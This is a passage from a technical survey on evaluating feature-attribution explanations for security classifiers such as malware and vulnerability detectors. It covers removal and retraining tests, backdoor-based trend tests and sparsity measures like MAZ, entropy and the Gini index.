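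The same difficulty would arise for malware with any program that fills in a missing permission based on the rest of the app. If the app's code sends text messages, the program will restore the permission to send them. Both studies concern only images, so their rankings of methods shouldn't be applied to security data, but the arithmetic of the login example applies to any kind of input.

### When random removal works just as well

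*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a C snippet that a network trained on the VulDeePecker data rated 100% vulnerable. Removing the 20% of tokens that Gradients ranked highest cut the score by 72.33 percentage points, and removing the top 20% from Integrated Gradients cut it by 72.39. Removing a random 20% cut it by more, 88.13 points, which the paper calls "random dominance".

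The likely cause is that the altered snippet is out of distribution. The network learned its scores from real code, and a snippet missing a fifth of its tokens is no longer code. Training did not determine what score such a string should get, so the result depends on how the network extrapolates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, an out-of-distribution detector flagged 10.15% of the untouched test images, but 64.24% of those from the deduction test and 99.99% of those from the synthetic test.

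On security data, He and colleagues ran only the deduction test, removing the top 10% of features. Random dominance was milder than on images but still appeared on DAMD and VulDeePecker. Random removal was more likely to change a verdict of "malicious" or "vulnerable" than a normal one. They conclude that the test does not suit anomaly detection.

That conclusion is too broad. A tenth of the largest DAMD app is more than 50,000 instructions, while Warnecke and colleagues replaced at most 400. Replacing LEMNA's top 400 instructions barely changed the score, so 400 no-ops alone do not disturb the network much, unless LEMNA happened to pick instructions that were already no-ops. IG's much smaller area under the curve on the same apps must then come mostly from which instructions it picked. The VulDeePecker results are less reassuring, because the curves there continue until 40 of the 50 tokens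 have been removed.

It helps to plot the random ranking first and end all curves where it begins to fall clearly, because beyond that point part of every drop occurs because the altered input is unusual. It also helps to measure the distance from each altered input to its nearest training sample, using the values in the network's last hidden layer, much as Picard and colleagues do for images.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt the network instead. They fine-tune a copy of it on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of the elements removed at random, so that its training data includes inputs with gaps. During the test they remove a random selection of the top-ranked features, never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole input. For a PDF file with 135 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 13. If the explanation marks 40 features as important, the test removes at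 most 13 of them at a time and averages over many draws.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded explanation methods with increasing amounts of random change, so they knew the correct order in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier metrics. Plain removal sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. F-Fidelity uses the same fine-tuned copy of the model for every explanation method, which limits the computation needed. On sparse binary vectors, the random removal during fine-tuning should apply only to features that are present, since otherwise the fine-tuning would change very little.

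### Trend-based tests

He et al. went further and removed no features. Their three tests check whether an explanation changes in step with something known about the network. Two of the tests use a backdoor. The tester adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training samples and gives those samples a false label. The network learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears, so the tester knows that the trigger is one thing the network relies on.

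The *evolving-model-with-backdoor test* runs as follows.

1. Continue training a finished network on data that includes samples with the trigger, and save a copy every few rounds.
2. Add the trigger to a sample and record the probability that each copy gives to the false label.
3. Explain the prediction of each copy and record what share of the trigger is among the top 10% of features.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two series, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in proportion.

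Suppose the trigger has four features, and the probability of the false label rises from 0.10 to 0.70 to 0.99 over three copies. If an explanation method ranks one, then three, then all four trigger features near the top, the correlation between that count and the probability is almost exactly 1.

The *partial-trigger test* keeps the backdoored network fixed and adds increasing portions of the trigger to a sample, from 10% to 100%. The probability of the false label and the share of the trigger that the explanation marks should both rise as more of the trigger is added.

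The *evolving-model test* needs no backdoor. The tester saves copies $M_0, \ldots, M_n$ during ordinary training and compares each with the one before it:

$$\Delta L_i = |l_i - l_{i-1}|, \qquad \Delta F_i = 1 - \frac{|F_i \cap F_{i-1}|}{|F|}$$

Here $l_i$ is the training loss of copy $i$, $F_i$ is its set of top-ranked features, and $|F|$ is the size of that set. The loss and the explanations should both change a lot early in training and settle later. The score is the correlation between the two series.

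For the security tasks, the triggers were a loop that never runs (VulDeePecker), an unusual combination of 4 of the 135 features (the PDF data) and 20 no-ops at the end of the program (DAMD). On VulDeePecker, IG did best, but its average correlation over the three tests was 0.45, which is still small on the scale that He and colleagues use. On DAMD, white-box methods mostly beat black-box methods. On the PDF data, the best methods were Gradients (0.66) and a variant of IG that averages squared results over noisy copies of the input (0.63).

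Plain IG did poorly in the trend tests on the PDF data, although both He and colleagues and Warnecke and colleagues found that it does well there on the removal test. This may be because IG multiplies by the difference between the feature and its baseline. With a baseline of zero, any feature whose value is 0 gets a relevance of 0. If the trigger depended partly on features being absent, IG could not mark them, while Gradients could. The trend tests may therefore have exposed a weakness in IG that zeroing features cannot reveal.

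The DAMD result also needs some caution. He and colleagues note that 0 stands for a no-op in this data, and the trigger consists of no-ops. If LIME and KernelSHAP hide instructions by setting them to 0, hiding the trigger changes nothing, so they cannot find it. A trigger made of other instructions would give a fairer comparison.

The evolving-model test can detect explanations that are insensitive to the network, but it can't confirm that the network relies on the marked features. A method that listed the features the network ignores would also score well, as long as the list stabilized when training did.

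Some outside evidence supports the trend tests, though it covers only one network and one pair of methods. He et al. trained an image network on aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. The network reached 90.10% accuracy on backgrounds alone and only 58.45% on objects alone, so a correct explanation should mark the background. The trend tests ranked the noise-averaged variant of IG above plain IG, and its explanations matched the background much better, with a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25.

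The tests also take more time and storage than removal, though five to ten saved copies are enough. The two backdoor tests require a network that the tester has altered, and a method that finds a planted trigger may still miss the weaker patterns that an ordinary detector uses. They are most useful as an additional check when the removal test gives similar results for the explanation and a random ranking.

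### Redundant and interacting features

In the toy detector, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together contribute 3 points to $z$, and $x_3$ contributes 2. An explanation that ranks the pair first is therefore correct about which features matter most, yet it gets a worse mean in the removal test (0.459) than one that starts with $x_3$ (0.440). This happens because removing $x_1$ doesn't change $z$ while $x_2$ is still present.

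Malware detectors have many features like this. A permission and the system call that needs it tend to occur together, and an app may contain several calls that do the same job. Removing such features as a group fixes the problem. If the pair counts as one removal, removing it first gives scores of 0.378 and 0.076, with a mean of 0.227, while removing $x_3$ first gives 0.622 and 0.076, with a mean of 0.349. The explanation that puts the pair first now scores better, as it should.

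Features can also interact in the opposite way. Suppose the detector adds the 3 points only if an app has both $x_1$ and $x_2$, for example access to the contacts and access to the internet. Removing either one lowers the score from 0.924 to 0.378, and then removing the other changes nothing. The second feature looks worthless on the removal curve, although it was as necessary as the first.

An evaluator can find both kinds of interaction by removing the top features in pairs and comparing each pair's drop in $z$ with the sum of the two features' separate drops. The two figures are equal when the features act independently. The joint drop is 3 for both the interchangeable pair and the pair that works only together, but the separate drops are 0 and 0 for the first and 3 and 3 for the second. The comparison should use $z$ rather than the final score, because the softmax is nonlinear and makes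 independent features seem to interact. Testing every pair among ten top features takes only 45 runs. Pairs won't reveal a group of three interchangeable features, so it also helps to build groups from knowledge of the data.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with out-of-distribution inputs by training a new network on them. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), the tester removes the top-ranked features from every training and test sample, trains a new network on the altered training samples, and measures its accuracy on the altered test samples. Because the new network was trained on samples with missing features, a drop in accuracy should mean that information has been lost. On images, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking, and only two methods, both of which combine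 explanations of many noisy copies of the input, beat it.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because every method and removal level needs its own network, and Hooker and colleagues trained each one five times to average out random variation. Repeating the comparison of six methods on four security systems at five removal levels, with five training runs each, would require training 600 networks.

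The gaps left by removed tokens can also reveal the class. Suppose an explanation method marks tokens near the start of vulnerable snippets and near the end of safe ones. The new network can then predict the class from the position of the gaps, without any of the removed tokens. Accuracy stays high, so a good explanation looks bad. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the cause as a spurious correlation between the mask (the pattern of removed positions) and the label.

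Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the size of this leak on CIFAR-10. A network that received only the masks, with no pixel values at all, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. They write the problem as an identity:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The left side is the information that the altered input $x'$ carries about the class $C$, which determines the accuracy after retraining. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining features, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask $M$. The third cancels the second only if the altered input hides the mask. If the replacement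 value is easy to spot, the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask is included in the left side.

Their remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the gaps hard to spot by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It also skips the retraining. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds, against 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Rankings of explanation methods also became more consistent. With a fixed replacement value, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings (rank correlation −0.01 after retraining). With the new replacement, the correlation was 0.61. The main argument for skipping the retraining is that, when the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84, up from 0.15 with the fixed value.

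ROAD works because neighbouring pixels look alike, and a list of permissions has no such neighbours. Yes/no features are still partly protected, because a zero inserted by the tester looks the same as an original zero, so the new network can't tell directly which features were removed. No-ops and zero vectors in code are much easier to recognise.

Song, Cha and Seo found a fault in both ROAR and ROAD (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, 2023, revised for a workshop in 2026). They blurred relevance maps without using the network, so the blurring could not add any information about the network. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 image comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. Masks that form solid blocks score better on both tests, whether or not the blocks are in the right place. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 0.71 when a random half of the pixels was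 removed, but 0.28 when one random rectangle of the same size was removed.

Their experiments cover only images, but the finding has a counterpart in program code. LEMNA's fused lasso pushes neighbouring instructions towards the same relevance, which is a kind of blurring. In a retraining test on bytecode, LEMNA might gain from the shape of its masks alone. A control that removes random blocks of instructions as well as random single ones would show how large that gain is.

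Whatever replacement value is chosen, the retrained network is a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the toy detector ignores feature $x_5$, which usually occurs in apps that send text messages. An explanation that names $x_1$ and $x_2$ is correct, but once they are removed, a new network will learn to use $x_5$, and its accuracy will hardly fall. He and colleagues make the same point about weak statistical features that remain after the removal. The 2018 version of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced ROAR, notes that when variables are fully redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone. A reviewer whose report NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper says the goal of an importance estimate is unclear.

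The objection is decisive for an analyst who wants to know why a particular detector flagged a particular file. Retraining tests a property of the data, whether the class is still predictable without the removed features. This helps someone designing a new detector decide which measurements to collect. The objection applies less strongly to F-Fidelity's fine-tuned copy, because it starts from the original weights and its training does not depend on the explanations.

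### Programs that no longer run

Removing features from a feature vector can leave it describing an object that could not work in practice. An app that calls the text-message function without the required permission will fail at that call. A program with its key instructions replaced by no-ops may crash immediately, and a packet with a length of zero is malformed.

Whether the altered app would still run matters less for the removal test than it seems. The four classifiers that Warnecke and colleagues tested compute a score from a vector and never run the program. The test measures how that score depends on the vector, which can be scored even if the app is broken. Requiring working programs would also make many features impossible to test separately, because code and permissions depend on each other.

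Validity does matter in two situations. The first is when an invalid combination of features never occurs in the training data. The input is then out-of-distribution, and the random ranking should reveal the damage. The second is when someone wants to draw conclusions about attackers. If the malware score drops sharply without a certain instruction, the network relied on that instruction, but an attacker may be unable to delete it and still have working malware. Claims about evasion therefore require altered programs that still run and do harm.

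Replacing a single feature can fail when the detector calculates some features from others. For example, a connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. Setting only the mean to zero makes the vector contradictory, and the network can still compute the missing value from the other two features. It is better to alter the raw record and recompute all the features, or to remove the three together.

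### Methods that share the test's replacement value

Several explanation methods compute relevance by zeroing features, which is also how the test evaluates them. Picard and colleagues worked out what this implies for a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \ldots + w_dx_d + b$. Zeroing feature $i$ lowers the score by $w_ix_i$, and removed features stay removed at every later step, so the best possible order runs from the largest $w_ix_i$ to the smallest. IG with a zero baseline and the brute-force method both produce exactly this order. Gradients ranks features by $w_i$ alone, so it does worse whenever the feature values differ enough.

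If the test adds random noise to a feature instead of zeroing it, the size of the change in the score depends only on $w_i$. Picard and colleagues state that Gradients is then optimal, but their proof has a sign error. Their noise is always positive, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive, and the reverse order is best. Their result would hold for noise that lowers the values. In either case the change does not depend on $x_i$, so the ranking that is perfect under zeroing is no longer perfect.

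The conflict mostly disappears for yes/no features. Every present feature has the value 1, so $w_ix_i$ equals $w_i$, and the two rankings differ only in where absent features fall. The advantage is greatest for counts and traffic measurements.

The test and some explanation methods both set features to zero, but this overlap cannot explain the main result of Warnecke and colleagues. LIME and LEMNA both zero features to make their perturbations, yet both had a worse average than LRP, which replaces nothing. The overlap may explain part of IG's lead over Gradients. A shared replacement value can be appropriate if the analyst wants to know what the network would have decided without the permission, since a method built to answer that question should score well. But a claim that one method is more faithful in general should still hold when the test uses a replacement value that none of the methods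 uses.

Most of these problems can be checked without retraining anything:

| Problem | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value is itself evidence | Confident verdict on an input made only of replacement values | Repeat with values drawn from training samples |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | A random ranking lowers the score about as much | End the curves where the random one starts to fall |
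| Redundant or interacting features | Flat steps in the curve, followed by a sudden drop | Remove the top features in pairs and known groups |
| Mask reveals the class (retraining only) | A network trained on the masks alone is accurate | Use a replacement value that is hard to spot |
| Blocks do better than scattered features (retraining only) | Random blocks beat random single features | Compare each method with random blocks too |
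| Method and test share a replacement value | The winner changes with the replacement value | Add a value that none of the methods uses |

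## Computing sparsity

The removal test uses only an explanation's ranking of the features. Two explanations with the same ranking get the same removal curve, even if one assigns nearly all its relevance to three features and the other spreads it over three hundred. Sparsity measures that difference and can be computed from the relevance vector alone, without running the network again.

### Mass around zero

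Warnecke and colleagues measure sparsity with the mass around zero (MAZ), the share of features whose scaled relevance lies within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$MAZ(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

Here $h$ is a histogram of the scaled relevances, normalised so that its bars have a total area of 1.

1. Divide every relevance by the largest absolute value in the vector. The scaled values $s_i$ lie between −1 and 1, and a relevance of zero stays at zero.
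2. Build the histogram of the scaled values.
3. For each $r$ from 0 to 1, add up the share of features between $-r$ and $r$.
4. Take the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a sparser explanation.

Suppose two methods explain the same ten-feature input. The first returns 4, −1, 0.2 and seven zeros, which scale to 1, −0.25, 0.05 and seven zeros. The second returns 2, 1.8, −1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1, −0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which scale to 1, 0.9, −0.8 and so on down to 0.1.

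| Distance $r$ | MAZ, sparse explanation | MAZ, dense explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.870 | 0.450 |

There is a shorter way to get the area. Feature $i$ enters the window when $r$ reaches $|s_i|$ and stays in it until $r = 1$, so it adds $1 - |s_i|$ to the total. Averaging over all $d$ features gives

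$$\int_0^1 MAZ(r)\,dr = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(1 - |s_i|\bigr) = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|s_i|$$

The area is one minus the mean absolute scaled relevance. In the example, the absolute values add up to 1.3 and 5.5, so the areas are 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 and 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. This formula avoids the rounding error of a histogram, where bars 0.02 wide can shift the area by up to 0.02. That is more than ten times the difference between 1 and the best area Warnecke and colleagues report.

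### What the area hides

The identity shows that the area depends only on the sum of the absolute relevances, the largest absolute relevance, and the number of features. A change in the largest absolute relevance or the number of features can change the score without making the explanation easier to read.

A single extreme relevance makes all the others small after scaling. If the top relevance in the dense explanation is 20 instead of 2, the other nine scale to between 0.01 and 0.09, and the area rises from 0.450 to 0.855. That is almost the score of the sparse explanation, although nine of the ten relevances have not changed. Sometimes the high score is fair because one feature really does dominate, but a numerical accident in one feature has the same effect.

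Features with zero relevance also raise the score. Adding 90 of them to the original dense explanation raises its area from 0.450 to 0.945, but the analyst still has to read the same ten features. A developer could therefore raise the sparsity score of every explanation by adding inputs that the network ignores.

Both effects arise because the area is a share. Multiplying one minus the area by the number of features gives an amount, the summed scaled relevance. In the 2019 paper, Warnecke and colleagues report an area of 0.9983 for Integrated Gradients (IG) on DAMD, the Android detector that reads up to about 520,000 instructions. For an app of that length, the sum is about 880. On the 135 features of the PDF detector Mimicus+, IG has a much lower area, 0.8575, but a sum of only about 19. A sum of 880 could come from 880 instructions with full relevance or 8,800 with a tenth of it, and either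 would take far longer to read than the PDF explanation.

Shreekumar and colleagues noticed the same problem when they trained XSEC, their self-explaining network, on 100, 200 and 500 features of Windows malware. Sparsity was similar for all three versions. They remark that 10 important features out of 100 score the same as 50 out of 500, although 10 are far easier to interpret.

### The 2019 and 2020 results

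Warnecke and colleagues computed the area for six methods on their four test systems. Higher values are better, unlike in the removal test. The brute-force row again comes from the 2019 version.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.998 | 0.839 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.873 |
| Gradients | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.949 | 0.816 | 0.867 |
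| LIME | 0.757 | 0.752 | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| SHAP | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| LEMNA | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.416 | 0.612 |
| Brute force | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.998 | 0.846 | 0.888 |

The white-box methods give sparser explanations on every system. Plain Gradients is nearly as sparse as IG and LRP but did badly on two systems in the removal test, so a sparse explanation can still pick the wrong features. The 2020 version gives IG's area on DAMD as 0.999 instead of 0.998. Differences in the third decimal matter on an input this long, since 0.001 corresponds to a summed relevance of 520 in the largest app.

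The 2019 paper summarises these results by describing white-box explanations as 19% sparser on average. This percentage compares the average areas, 0.875 for white-box methods and 0.713 for black-box methods. The gap looks much larger in mean scaled relevance, which is 0.125 for white-box methods and 0.287 for black-box methods, so black-box explanations give the reader 2.3 times as much relevance to go through.

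LEMNA's score on VulDeePecker is the lowest in the table. The average token has a scaled relevance of 0.58, and the MAZ curve climbs steeply near $r = 1$ because many tokens score almost as high as the top one. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to LEMNA's fused lasso.

The average areas on DAMD are 0.964 for LRP and 0.625 for LEMNA, but a count for one app shows the difference more plainly. DAMD flagged a sample of GoldDream, a malware family that intercepts text messages and calls and sends the data to an external server. After scaling, LRP left 14 features above 0.2, and LEMNA left 2,048. LEMNA marked every instruction in the excerpt that Warnecke and colleagues show from the code that handles incoming messages.

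For the Drebin+ column, Warnecke and colleagues probably left out the features that each app lacks. Brute force gives exactly zero relevance to those features. Its area of 0.849 means that the mean scaled relevance was about 0.15, so at least 15% of the counted features must have been present, yet any one app has only a few of Drebin+'s thousands of features. Leaving out the absent features is sensible, since counting them would have pushed the best methods close to 1, but anyone who repeats the experiment with all the features will get much higher areas.

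The table also lacks a random control. Random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each of the 135 features, have an average area of about 0.71, close to LEMNA's 0.727 and SHAP's 0.716 on Mimicus+. LEMNA may have scored near the random average because much of each explanation was sampling noise. Its mixture of three linear models has 405 coefficients on this input, and Warnecke and colleagues estimated them from 500 perturbations. Repeated runs of LEMNA on the same PDF file shared only about 30% of their top ten features. The random average rises with the number of features, to about 0.84 for 520,000, so it has to be recomputed for each system.

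### LEMNA's reversal in 2026

Shreekumar and colleagues measured MAZ again in 2026, on five security datasets. Their PDF malware data also has 135 features and about 5,000 files of each class, but the methods rank very differently. They call the Gradients method "saliency maps".

| Method | Mimicus+, 2020 | PDF malware, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LEMNA | 0.727 | 0.970 |
| SHAP | 0.716 | 0.942 |
| IG | 0.858 | 0.904 |
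| Gradients | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| LIME | 0.752 | 0.785 |

LEMNA went from the second-densest of six methods to the sparsest of ten. The sum of its scaled relevance values fell from the equivalent of about 37 features to about 4. It was also the sparsest method on phishing websites (0.935) and network intrusion (0.893). It could not run on the other two datasets because they have more than two classes.

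Warnecke and colleagues used yes/no input features, while Shreekumar and colleagues standardised theirs to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Standardising gives rare properties large values. A yes/no property that occurs in 1% of files becomes about 10 in a file that has it, while one that occurs in half the files becomes 1. IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a rare property can produce the extreme value that makes the rest look sparse. This may explain IG's rise, but it doesn't explain much about LEMNA's result.

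Differences in the code are a more likely cause. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own LEMNA with three linear models. Shreekumar and colleagues used published implementations where they existed, and they cite the code that Guo and colleagues released, which has a group model for PDF files. Shreekumar and colleagues timed the methods on one file at a time, which fits the per-file version better, but they don't specify which part of the code they ran. Gradients needs no perturbations or regression, and its score hardly changed, which also suggests that the implementations of the black-box methods are the cause.

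The scaling could have the same effect. The 2026 study normalises absolute relevances to the range from 0 to 1. If that means dividing by the largest value, the area is the same as in 2020, because MAZ ignores signs. If it means min-max scaling, which first subtracts the smallest value, the area can differ greatly. For an explanation with one relevance of 1 and nine of 0.8, dividing by the largest value gives an area of 0.18. Min-max scaling turns the nine into zeros and gives 0.90, so a method that marks everything would look very sparse. The area for Gradients would hardly change, because some of its 135 values are almost certainly close to zero already.

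Min-max scaling is even worse for signed relevances. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* uses it before counting the share of features below each threshold. Applied to the signed values of the sparse ten-feature example, it moves the seven irrelevant features from 0 to 0.2. It also moves the one feature that counts against the verdict from −0.25 to 0, which makes that feature look irrelevant. The area falls from 0.870 to 0.736. The 2020 definition of MAZ requires only that relevances be scaled to the range from −1 to 1, and a programmer who stretches the values to fill that range gets an area of 0.328. The 2019 wording avoids this ambiguity because it specifies division by the largest absolute value.

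The study's rankings may depend on this choice. It found larger areas for IG and LRP than for DeepLift on the CICIDS-2017 traffic data and the reverse on NSL-KDD, another intrusion dataset. Anyone with the relevance vectors from either of these studies could check this in minutes by scaling them both ways. Until then, the two LEMNA figures should not appear in one table as if they measured the same thing. The sparser explanations were not much more repeatable either, since two runs of LEMNA on the 2026 PDF data shared only 38% of their top ten features.

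### All-zero explanations

If an explanation gives every feature a relevance of zero, scaling by the largest value means dividing by zero. Depending on the program, the calculation stops, returns an undefined number, or skips the scaling. If it skips the scaling, all the features stay at zero and the area is 1, the best possible score. Any explanation with nonzero relevance has an area of at most $1 - 1/d$, because its top feature always scales to 1.

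Shreekumar and colleagues encountered this case when they removed parts of XSEC's training objective one at a time. XSEC learns masks that select features, and one term of the objective penalises masks that resemble each other. Without that term, the network trained on phishing websites learned masks made entirely of zeros, so its explanations were zero for every sample. The remaining terms rewarded this result because an all-zero mask is as sparse as possible.

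Empty explanations, which contain only zeros, can inflate a method's average sparsity. Suppose a method returns empty explanations for 30% of the inputs and has an average area of 0.70 on the rest. If each empty explanation is counted as having an area of 1, the overall average rises to 0.79. In the Drebin+ experiments, SHAP returned only zeros for at least one benign Android app, and Warnecke and colleagues do not state how they counted such cases in SHAP's area of 0.783.

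Scaling discards the original size of the relevances, so an explanation whose largest value is 0.000001 looks the same as one whose largest value is 0.9. If the small values are rounding noise, scaling makes them look like an ordinary explanation. Checking the largest relevance before scaling catches both all-zero and nearly zero explanations. The evaluator should exclude these from the sparsity average and report their number separately.

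### Other formulas

Researchers outside security have measured sparsity in several other ways. The simplest is to count the features whose relevance reaches a fixed threshold. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for language models, computes the share of words or word parts with a relevance of at least 0.1 in absolute value. A lower share is better, but a share of zero is undesirable because it means that nothing stood out. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, includes a similar share among its measures. Results can change with the choice of threshold, since a threshold of 0.2, for example, would count a feature at 0.21 but not one at 0.19. A MAZ curve contains the shares for all thresholds.

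Entropy needs no threshold. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) divides each absolute relevance by their sum, which gives every feature a fraction $p_i$ of the total, and defines the complexity of the explanation as

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one feature has all the relevance and $\ln d$ if all $d$ features have the same amount. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ gives an effective number of features, which is easier to interpret. This number is 1.9 for the sparse ten-feature example and 8.6 for the dense one, and adding features with zero relevance changes neither. *DocXEval* normalises the entropy so that samples with different numbers of features are comparable, but the result, like a share, then depends on how many zeros there are. Dividing by $\ln d$ gives 0.93 for the dense example with ten features and 0.47 after 90 zeros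 are added.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, sorts the absolute relevances from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \ldots \le c_{(d)}$, and computes

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 if all features have the same relevance and approaches 1 if a single feature out of many has all of it. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the index to compare Integrated Gradients explanations of networks trained in different ways.

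The table applies these formulas to the examples above.

| Explanation | MAZ area | Features above 0.2 | Effective number | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.870 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Dense | 0.450 | 8 | 8.6 | 0.30 |
| Dense, top value ten times larger | 0.855 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Dense, with 90 added zeros | 0.945 | 8 | 8.6 | 0.93 |

The extreme value affects every column and distorts the threshold count most. The added zeros affect every column except the count and the effective number.

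The best-known argument for the Gini index comes from a signal-processing paper, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which tested fifteen measures against six criteria and found that only the Gini index met them all. Most of the criteria come from research on inequality of wealth. Sparsity should fall when part of a large value is moved to a smaller one ("Robin Hood") or when the same amount is added to every value. It should stay the same when all values are multiplied by a constant or when an exact copy of the whole vector is appended to it ("Cloning"). It should rise when one value grows without limit or when zeros are appended to the vector ("Babies").

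The MAZ area was not among the fifteen measures, but by the identity it meets every criterion except Robin Hood. Moving relevance between two features below the top one changes neither the sum nor the maximum, so the area stays the same. For example, scaled relevances of 1, 0.3 and eight zeros have the same area as 1, 0.15, 0.15 and seven zeros, although the second explanation has one more feature to read.

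However, two of the criteria, Cloning and Babies, are suited to comparing signals of different lengths, not to estimating how long an analyst will take to read an explanation. Cloning requires that 10 important features out of 100 score the same as 50 out of 500, and Babies requires the score to rise when inputs that the network ignores are added. Appending a copy of the vector to itself doubles both the effective number and the reading time.

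None of these formulas measures whether a few features are enough to explain the verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a satellite image that is almost entirely forest. An explanation that marks one small patch gets a better Gini score than one that marks the whole forest, although the small patch is misleading. A malware verdict may likewise rest on thirty weak signs, in which case a faithful explanation has to be long.

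### Counting the features that are enough

Other measures use the model to determine how many features an explanation needs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, describes the *effective complexity* that Nguyen and Martínez proposed in 2020. Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must stay in the input to keep the expected loss in the model's performance within a tolerance.

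The toy detector from the removal test has a malicious score of $\sigma(z)$, with $z = -2.2 + 3\max(x_1, x_2) + 2x_3 - 0.3x_4$, and the explanation ranks $x_3$ first and $x_1$ second. Keeping only $x_3$ and zeroing the rest gives a score of 0.450, which is too low for a malicious verdict. Keeping both $x_3$ and $x_1$ gives 0.943. If the tolerance is that the verdict must not change, the effective complexity is 2. Computing the measure requires a replacement value for the missing features, so it has the same weaknesses as the removal test.

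Logic-based methods prove that a set of features is enough to determine the classifier's verdict. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* compares SHAP with one such method, VoTE-XAI, which starts with all the feature values of an alert and drops them one at a time. After each step, it checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the same verdict, whatever values the dropped features take. If they don't, it puts the last feature back. No feature can be removed from the final set without losing this guarantee, but a different, smaller set may exist.

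In the toy detector, $x_1 = 1$ is enough on its own for a malicious verdict, because $z$ is 0.5 even in the worst case. The same is true of $x_2 = 1$. The verdict therefore has two minimal explanations with one feature each, while the Shapley values in the earlier example are positive for three features.

The 5G study counted the features in explanations of 268 correctly detected attacks in three datasets. For SHAP, it counted every feature with positive relevance, and for VoTE-XAI, it counted the features in one minimal explanation.

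| Dataset | Alerts explained | Input features | SHAP | VoTE-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (floods and port scans) | 88 | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA (attacks on the mobile control plane) | 80 | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (attacks on session control in the 5G core) | 100 | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

These counts again show why shares mislead about sparsity. SHAP's explanations are about three times as long for MSA as for 5G-NIDD, even though SHAP marks a smaller share of the features in MSA (12% to 19%) than in 5G-NIDD (22% to 27%).

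The comparison favours VoTE-XAI because the study set no relevance threshold for SHAP, to avoid missing a feature through an arbitrary cut-off. A feature with a relevance of 0.0001 therefore counts as much as the top one, although an analyst would be unlikely to read that far down the list. Counting SHAP's features above several thresholds would have shown how much of the gap comes from tiny values. VoTE-XAI's short lists also omit information, because one alert can have hundreds of minimal explanations and the analyst sees only one. In the toy detector, an analyst who sees $x_1$ would not learn that the app has a second way to send text messages.

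The detector in this study was XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and VoTE-XAI works only on such models. The numbers therefore don't apply to neural networks, but the same counting method can be used there as long as both explanation methods follow comparable rules.

### What to report

The most useful single figure is the number of features whose scores exceed a stated threshold, such as 0.2, after division by the largest absolute score. It should be given as a median with a range, because the average doesn't show whether a few explanations are very long. Additional counts at 0.1 and 0.5 show whether the result depends on the threshold, and the effective number of features is a check that needs no threshold.

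If a study reports the MAZ area for comparison with earlier work, it should also give the number of features, the exact scaling formula, the rule for absent features and the averaging method. DAMD's shortest app has eight instructions, so its area can't exceed 0.875, however good the explanation is. Averaging the areas app by app gives this app as much influence as the longest one, while pooling all the relevances in one histogram gives it almost none.

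Scoring a random vector of the same length in the same way gives a baseline for judging which areas are meaningful. Publishing the unscaled relevance vectors would help most, because other researchers could then compute any of these measures.

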